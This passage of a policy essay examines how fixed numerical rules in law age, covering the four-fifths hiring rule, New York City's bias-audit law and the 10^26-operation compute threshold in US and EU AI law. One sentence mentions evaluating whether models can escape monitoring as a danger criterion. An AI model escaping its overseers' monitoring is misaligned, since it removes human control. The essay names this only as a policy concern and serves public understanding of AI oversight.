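Precise rules become outdated faster than broad standards. Judge Hand could apply the duty of reasonable care to radio receivers, although courts had developed that duty long before radio existed. A number written into a rule can't be adapted to new technology in that way. But numbers are easier to agree on, and companies dislike open-ended duties because they can't tell in advance how to comply. Governor Hochul made this objection to New York's ban on "unreasonable" risk.

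### The four-fifths rule

In the early 1970s, a committee of testing specialists advising California's fair employment commission needed a quick way to spot hiring tests that might be screening out one group of applicants. The committee compared groups' pass rates and set the threshold at a ratio of 80%, which the consultant Dan Biddle describes as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted the threshold in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

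Suppose a firm's hiring test passes 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 45/60 = 0.75. Because this is below 0.8, federal agencies would generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the test disadvantages one group, whether or not the employer intended it. This does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still show that the test measures something the job needs.

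The ratio is misleading when very few or very many people apply. If 20 men and 20 women applied, the pass rates of 60% and 45% above would mean that 12 men and 9 women passed. A test that treated both groups alike would produce a gap of three or more people by chance roughly four times in ten. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied and the firm passed 60% of the men and 50% of the women, the ratio would be 0.83, which is above the line, but chance could not explain the gap of 1,000 people.

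The 1978 guidelines cautioned that a large gap may mean little when it is based on small numbers, and that a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant. Employers remembered the 80% threshold better than these cautions. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes the 80% rule as an ingrained hiring convention that employers and software developers have strong reasons to aim for. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

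### What New York City borrowed

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, calculated as in the four-fifths rule.

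The city adopted the calculation but left out the 80% threshold and the federal cautions about statistical significance. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish it and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results.

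A ratio of pass rates suits a test that people pass or fail, but much hiring software gives each applicant a score. The city's rules therefore compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison is of little use when an employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can have similar shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Under the law's definition no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

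Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far these applicants could change a result. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get through, the ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the software had accepted all 50, the ratio would be 1.2.

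On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance. In at least one audit, the auditor had even invented the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

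### Who complied, and who checked

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites as job applicants would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, but the researchers could not say how many of the employers that posted neither had broken the law.

The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

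Employers also have a reason not to check for bias, because posting a low ratio can give evidence to someone suing for discrimination, while failing to post costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if someone notices. The EEOC could have used the published ratios, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases of this kind the lowest priority. Rejected applicants can still sue if they find out that the employer used the software.

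The city rarely noticed problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a state comptroller's audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, which called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. The department agreed to most of the recommendations.

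The law only partly supports Collingridge's worry. Legislators chose a measure that dates from the era of paper tests before anyone knew how to audit scoring software, and auditors now calculate it whether or not it fits. But hiring discrimination was already well understood in 2021. The law failed mainly because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city barely checked, and a better formula would not have fixed either problem.

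### How a reporting threshold spread

The training threshold of 10^26 operations is a better test of the argument, because nobody in 2023 knew which models would turn out to be dangerous. AI researchers had long compared training runs by number of operations, but officials chose where to draw the line, so the threshold was not quite a practitioner norm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on models above it. The order also told the Commerce Department to define which models were covered and keep that definition up to date, with the 10^26 figure serving until then.

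President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had settled on a replacement for the figure. By then, state bills were already using it. California adopted it as the threshold in SB 53, and New York used it in the final RAISE Act. According to CSIS, EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark but chose a lower threshold. As a result, permanent state laws now use a stopgap from a federal reporting duty to determine which models they cover.

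The texts differ in what they count and in how a model below the line can come within the law.

| Text | Threshold | What counts | Reaching models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023, revoked 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, without further detail | Commerce Department could redefine the line |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs | Training, with a lower line for fine-tuned versions | State agency would have updated the line by regulation |
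| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | New legislation |
| EU AI Act, top tier | 10^25 operations | All training, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Commission can designate a model |
| Michigan H.B. 4668, pending | More than $5 million on the model and $100 million on all models in a year | Computing costs | None |

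Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. SB 53 covers the model because it counts both stages, which total 1.1 × 10^26. Pretraining alone would fall below the law's threshold. California's legislators were right to count both, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning. The EU also counts the computing used to generate training data with another model, which SB 53 does not mention.

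### The threshold in 2026

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that someone from Anthropic confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. If so, these models fall below California's threshold even when reinforcement learning is counted.

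SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as long as at least one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the company has published a compliance framework. One reply to the forum post noted that the disclosure does not rule out that its largest models exceed that threshold. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a Claude model below the threshold does not need one, however capable it is.

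Outsiders' figures had already shown the gap. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 was not on the list, yet it scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The companies' test conditions differed, so the exact difference in scores means little, but a threshold that covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one is a poor guide to danger.

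Outsiders also cannot count operations reliably. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who replied to backslashN, had estimated that one generation of Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations and had to revise the estimate sharply after the disclosure. This is partly because chips work faster with less precise numbers, so knowing which chips a company used, and for how long, is not enough to work out how many operations it carried out. California therefore depends largely on what developers disclose.

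The threshold will also become less useful if algorithms keep improving. In Nesov's rough illustration, if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods make training about three times as efficient, a company could now build an equally capable model with 10^26. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but the same reasoning applies to any compute threshold. Each gain in efficiency moves some models below the threshold without making them less capable, which weakens the law even though its text stays the same.

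### Would another measure have been better?

Legislators who had waited until late 2026 would have had a different measure to consider. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

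Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and described drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit on loss alone could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

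Anthropic would rather judge finished models by what they can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves, with outside evaluators observing. These criteria are closer to what people fear but harder to write into law. A developer can estimate how many computing operations training will take before it begins, but learns what a model can do only afterwards, and the test results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try.

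Kaplow's argument suggests a way to combine a numerical threshold with case-by-case review. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so officials could examine each model individually. The threshold would then be used as it was in 2023, to identify which models the government should look at first. It does harm when people also take it to mean that the remaining models are safe. Governor Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that its focus on large, expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

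### Ways to keep a law current

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend details of a law unless Parliament or the member states object. The Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for changing the threshold. It was still 10^25 when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. The EU has had less need than California to change its threshold, because it is ten times lower and covers far more models. Epoch AI counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds.

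The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. It has not done so in any well-known case. This power is the best suited to a small, efficient and dangerous model, and companies may behave more carefully because it exists, but nobody can yet tell how quickly the Commission would use it.

California's legislators gave up two ways to update their AI law. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the threshold by regulation every year. The legislators also dropped a provision in an early version of SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to tell them if smaller developers might create catastrophic risks. Bringing those developers under the law would still have required a new statute, a route CSIS calls longer but more democratic than the EU's.

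SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's disclosure gives the department an obvious subject, but the legislature does not have to follow the department's advice.

The European Commission also considers each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The list of bans has grown from eight to nine since 2024, but this required ordinary legislation because the Commission can only propose a new ban.

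A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators to revisit a law, because the law ends on a set date unless they renew it. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was due to expire on 1 May 2025. In the session before that date, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its disclosure duties to the cases they thought mattered. This is the clearest example of an updating device working as intended, since legislators had to reconsider the law while their first choices were still recent. But a company may put off complying with a law that could soon expire, and opponents can end a law by delaying its renewal.

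### Laws that changed before anyone could freeze them

Recent AI law has changed often. The executive order lasted less than 15 months. New York rewrote the RAISE Act and Colorado postponed its AI Act before either took effect. New York City delayed Local Law 144 twice. The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to start, and the federal model card rule will have lasted about two years.

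Most of these changes loosened or delayed a duty. Some reflected experience, as in Utah, where regulators had seen the first year of the law. Many reflected lobbying, a change of government or a missed deadline. ONC repealed the model card rule before it had good evidence about who used the cards. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct when they discovered a mistake. A law that changes for other reasons is flexible, but that flexibility does not make lawmakers any better at learning from mistakes.

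Other laws do stay fixed. Legislators wrote California's bot law before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, and they have not updated it since. Few companies had much reason to want a change, because the law requires so little of them. Legislators seem to quickly revise laws that cost powerful companies money, but they can leave weak ones unchanged for years. That pattern is based on a handful of laws, but it suggests that legislators should worry more about a rule that is too narrow than about one that is too strict.

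### What happens while legislators wait

Norms become fixed even while lawmakers wait, because customers and suppliers adapt to whatever companies do. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology becomes harder to control as its use spreads. By the time New York City required audits, employers across the country already used automated hiring tools. Most leased the tools from vendors, who held the data that auditors needed, and the city had power over the employers but not over vendors elsewhere. A law passed before this market formed could have shaped the contracts from the beginning.

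Companies also revise norms to suit themselves. Several AI developers quietly loosened their safety frameworks, and four large ones settled on a robots.txt signal for AI training while the IETF's working group was still debating. The companies may have had good reasons, but outsiders had no say. A later legislature will find these versions in use and be told that changing them would disrupt the industry.

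Waiting can still be right when officials could learn something specific in the meantime. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are meant to help them learn, but Local Law 144 also relied on disclosure and produced little evidence. Employers could disclose nothing without explaining why, the city kept no collection of the audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit when they posted a new one.

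Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency in a standard machine-readable format and to keep old audits online. Legislators could adopt these requirements without knowing which measure of fairness is best, and the collected audits would help them find out. Collecting audits this way would also take much less work than the hundreds of hours the researchers spent searching company websites. Although the current law is flawed, the researchers would have found almost no audits without it.
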